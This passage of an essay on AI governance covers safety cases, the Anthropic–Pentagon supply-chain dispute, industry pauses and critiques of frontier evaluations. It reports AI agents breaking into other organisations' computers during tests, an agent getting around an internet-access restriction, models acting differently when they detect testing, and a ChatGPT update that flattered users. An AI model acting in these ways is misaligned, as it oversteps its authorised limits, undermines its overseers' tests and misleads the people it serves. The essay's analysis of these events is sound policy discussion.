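These weaknesses do not make the exercise a failure. They are visible because the team wrote down its limits and published its results, which companies rarely do in such detail.

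### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the case as a paperwork exercise and missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

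Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe how formal compliance allowed officials and companies in Japan to overlook uncomfortable safety problems before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. They still want AI developers to document more. They think good records reduce a careful company's legal risk, since American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not only by what is common. For example, in 1932 a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio, even though most tugboats lacked one.

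A safety case is most likely to mislead when the people writing it already want its conclusion to be true. This applies to a company with a launch date and to an assessor who hopes the company will hire it again. It helps to set the numerical limits before testing and to give someone outside the company the data and a reason to look for flaws.

Researchers have also adapted safety cases to frontier models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it fails as models improve. The argument from trust is hard to support as long as models can often tell that they are being tested.

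Safety cases for cars and frontier models also differ in timing. A car's safety case covers its use on the road, but Kierans and colleagues point out that a frontier model can be dangerous during development, when the company uses it internally. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, before any customer was involved, so a safety case written only for release would have come too late to prevent them.

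### Refusing the work

Some developers have objected to particular uses of AI altogether. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the Pentagon's Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Google promised not to build AI for weapons and let the contract expire the following year. In February 2025 it dropped that promise, and its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

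The protest changed Google's policy for almost seven years, but Maven continued because other companies took over the work. The protest also had little to do with testing, since the employees objected to helping with war at all.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon bears more directly on whether AI is ready to be deployed. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Hegseth's January 2026 memo made such terms general policy. Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully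 autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be needed.

The refusal was therefore narrow. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays a report that the US military had used Claude even in the January operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

On 27 February Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a supplier that might expose the military to dangers such as sabotage. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge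 says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The government has a serious argument, because a commander who depends on software in a fight needs to know that it won't refuse an order. Government lawyers told the California court that the Pentagon has to be able to trust the supplier because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that it can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that keeping control over lawful uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty for the military.

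The courts have split over the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic, which the company had to challenge in two places because the Pentagon relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, denied it a hearing and exceeded the law. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the government's whole technical case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. Michael had relied on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, but the government later abandoned that claim. He also runs the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

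Lin also noted that, days before labelling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. It is hard to believe he feared sabotage from a product he was trying to force the company to provide.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they read the law as depending "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).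 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the wider ban across the government is gone. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with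 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government has argued that the model is opaque, and at the hearing in May one of the judges in the majority called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin also considered it opaque but drew the opposite conclusion, since every other company's model is a black box too. If the Pentagon can't tell by inspection whether a model will refuse an order, it also can't tell whether the model will pick the wrong target. Whatever the courts decide, it has to test for both, and it has fewer people to oversee such tests than it had two years ago.

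Anthropic's refusal did little to slow the Pentagon, because a rival was ready to sell. It did lead to public debate about reliability. Some of the rival's staff sided with Anthropic, and the court record in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a supporting brief from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

Both companies had a financial stake in how they responded. OpenAI gained a customer, while Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But a reputation for caution is valuable to a company that sells to banks and hospitals. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul.

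### Calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company less than four months later. The letter probably helped to put AI risk on the political agenda that year, but it asked companies to give up an advantage without offering a way to check that their rivals had done the same.

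In July 2026, another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for a slower pace. By then AI companies had more direct reasons to slow down, because their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it put its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic stopped some hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

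OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month another of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses are the best evidence so far that a leading company can stop for safety reasons and survive. The shelved model is especially encouraging, since its developer kept it off the market because of a test result. But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. None had published a failure rate that would trigger a halt, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had stopped early enough or for long enough.

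Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Using evaluators slows a company the least of the three measures. Coordinating the pace requires agreement among rivals who may fear each other and competition law, and Trump has said the United States will not be "putting on brakes". The voluntary White House accord of 29 September includes outside auditors but sets no common pace.

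Amodei has an interest in his proposal, since a company near the front benefits if everyone slows down together and its rivals can't overtake it. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and a company that is behind has just as much interest in opposing it.

Seven months earlier, however, Anthropic had loosened its own safety policy, which had included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026, three days before Hegseth's directive. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

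The change fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a close rival leads a team to cut back on safety. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones will build the next model. But a promise to pause only when well ahead is weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The new policy didn't prevent Anthropic from pausing some of its work that summer, but it removed a commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

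### Are frontier evaluations the right tests?

Some researchers think the safety work done by AI companies is part of the problem. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by the research group AI Now Institute, argues that technologists have replaced established safety standards with vague ideas about "capabilities" and "alignment". It calls capability evaluations and red-teaming (paying people to attack a system to find its weaknesses) a "weak substitute" for the military's existing test and evaluation. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that militaries are giving up proven methods for claims that don't meet even basic safety thresholds.

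A capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon, while a military test checks whether a system does its job reliably enough in the conditions where soldiers will use it. A model could pass every evaluation for biological and cyber risks and still mistake farm vehicles for missile launchers in the snow. Presenting the results of capability evaluations as proof that a model is ready for combat is the mistake that the AI Now Institute describes.

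The AI Now Institute is less convincing when it puts most of the blame on AI companies. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office, and he said he wanted faster deployment, not better alignment. AI Now campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so it is likely to look harder for their faults than for the government's. The Pentagon needs both kinds of test, because the older methods are not enough on their own for learned components, as the runway network showed, and military testers have little experience with some dangers that frontier evaluations cover, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

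Other researchers and developers, most prominently at OpenAI, hold that people learn to make AI safe by deploying it. They argue that developers can't anticipate everything millions of users will do before release, so it is safer to release systems in small steps and fix what goes wrong than to release a much more powerful system after years of private work. The National Academies agree that some failures appear only in use.

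A mistake by OpenAI supports both the case for learning from public use and the case for more caution before release. In April 2025, the company was preparing an update to ChatGPT. Automated tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and ChatGPT began to flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or delusions. Users complained, and the company withdrew the update within days.

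Deployment revealed the flattery quickly because users could see it, whereas a missed tumour can go unnoticed. OpenAI could also restore the old version for all users at once. But the company earns money from every release, so it has a motive to count use as research. A company that wants the public to accept use as research should publish what it learned from each release and what would have led it to withdraw that release.
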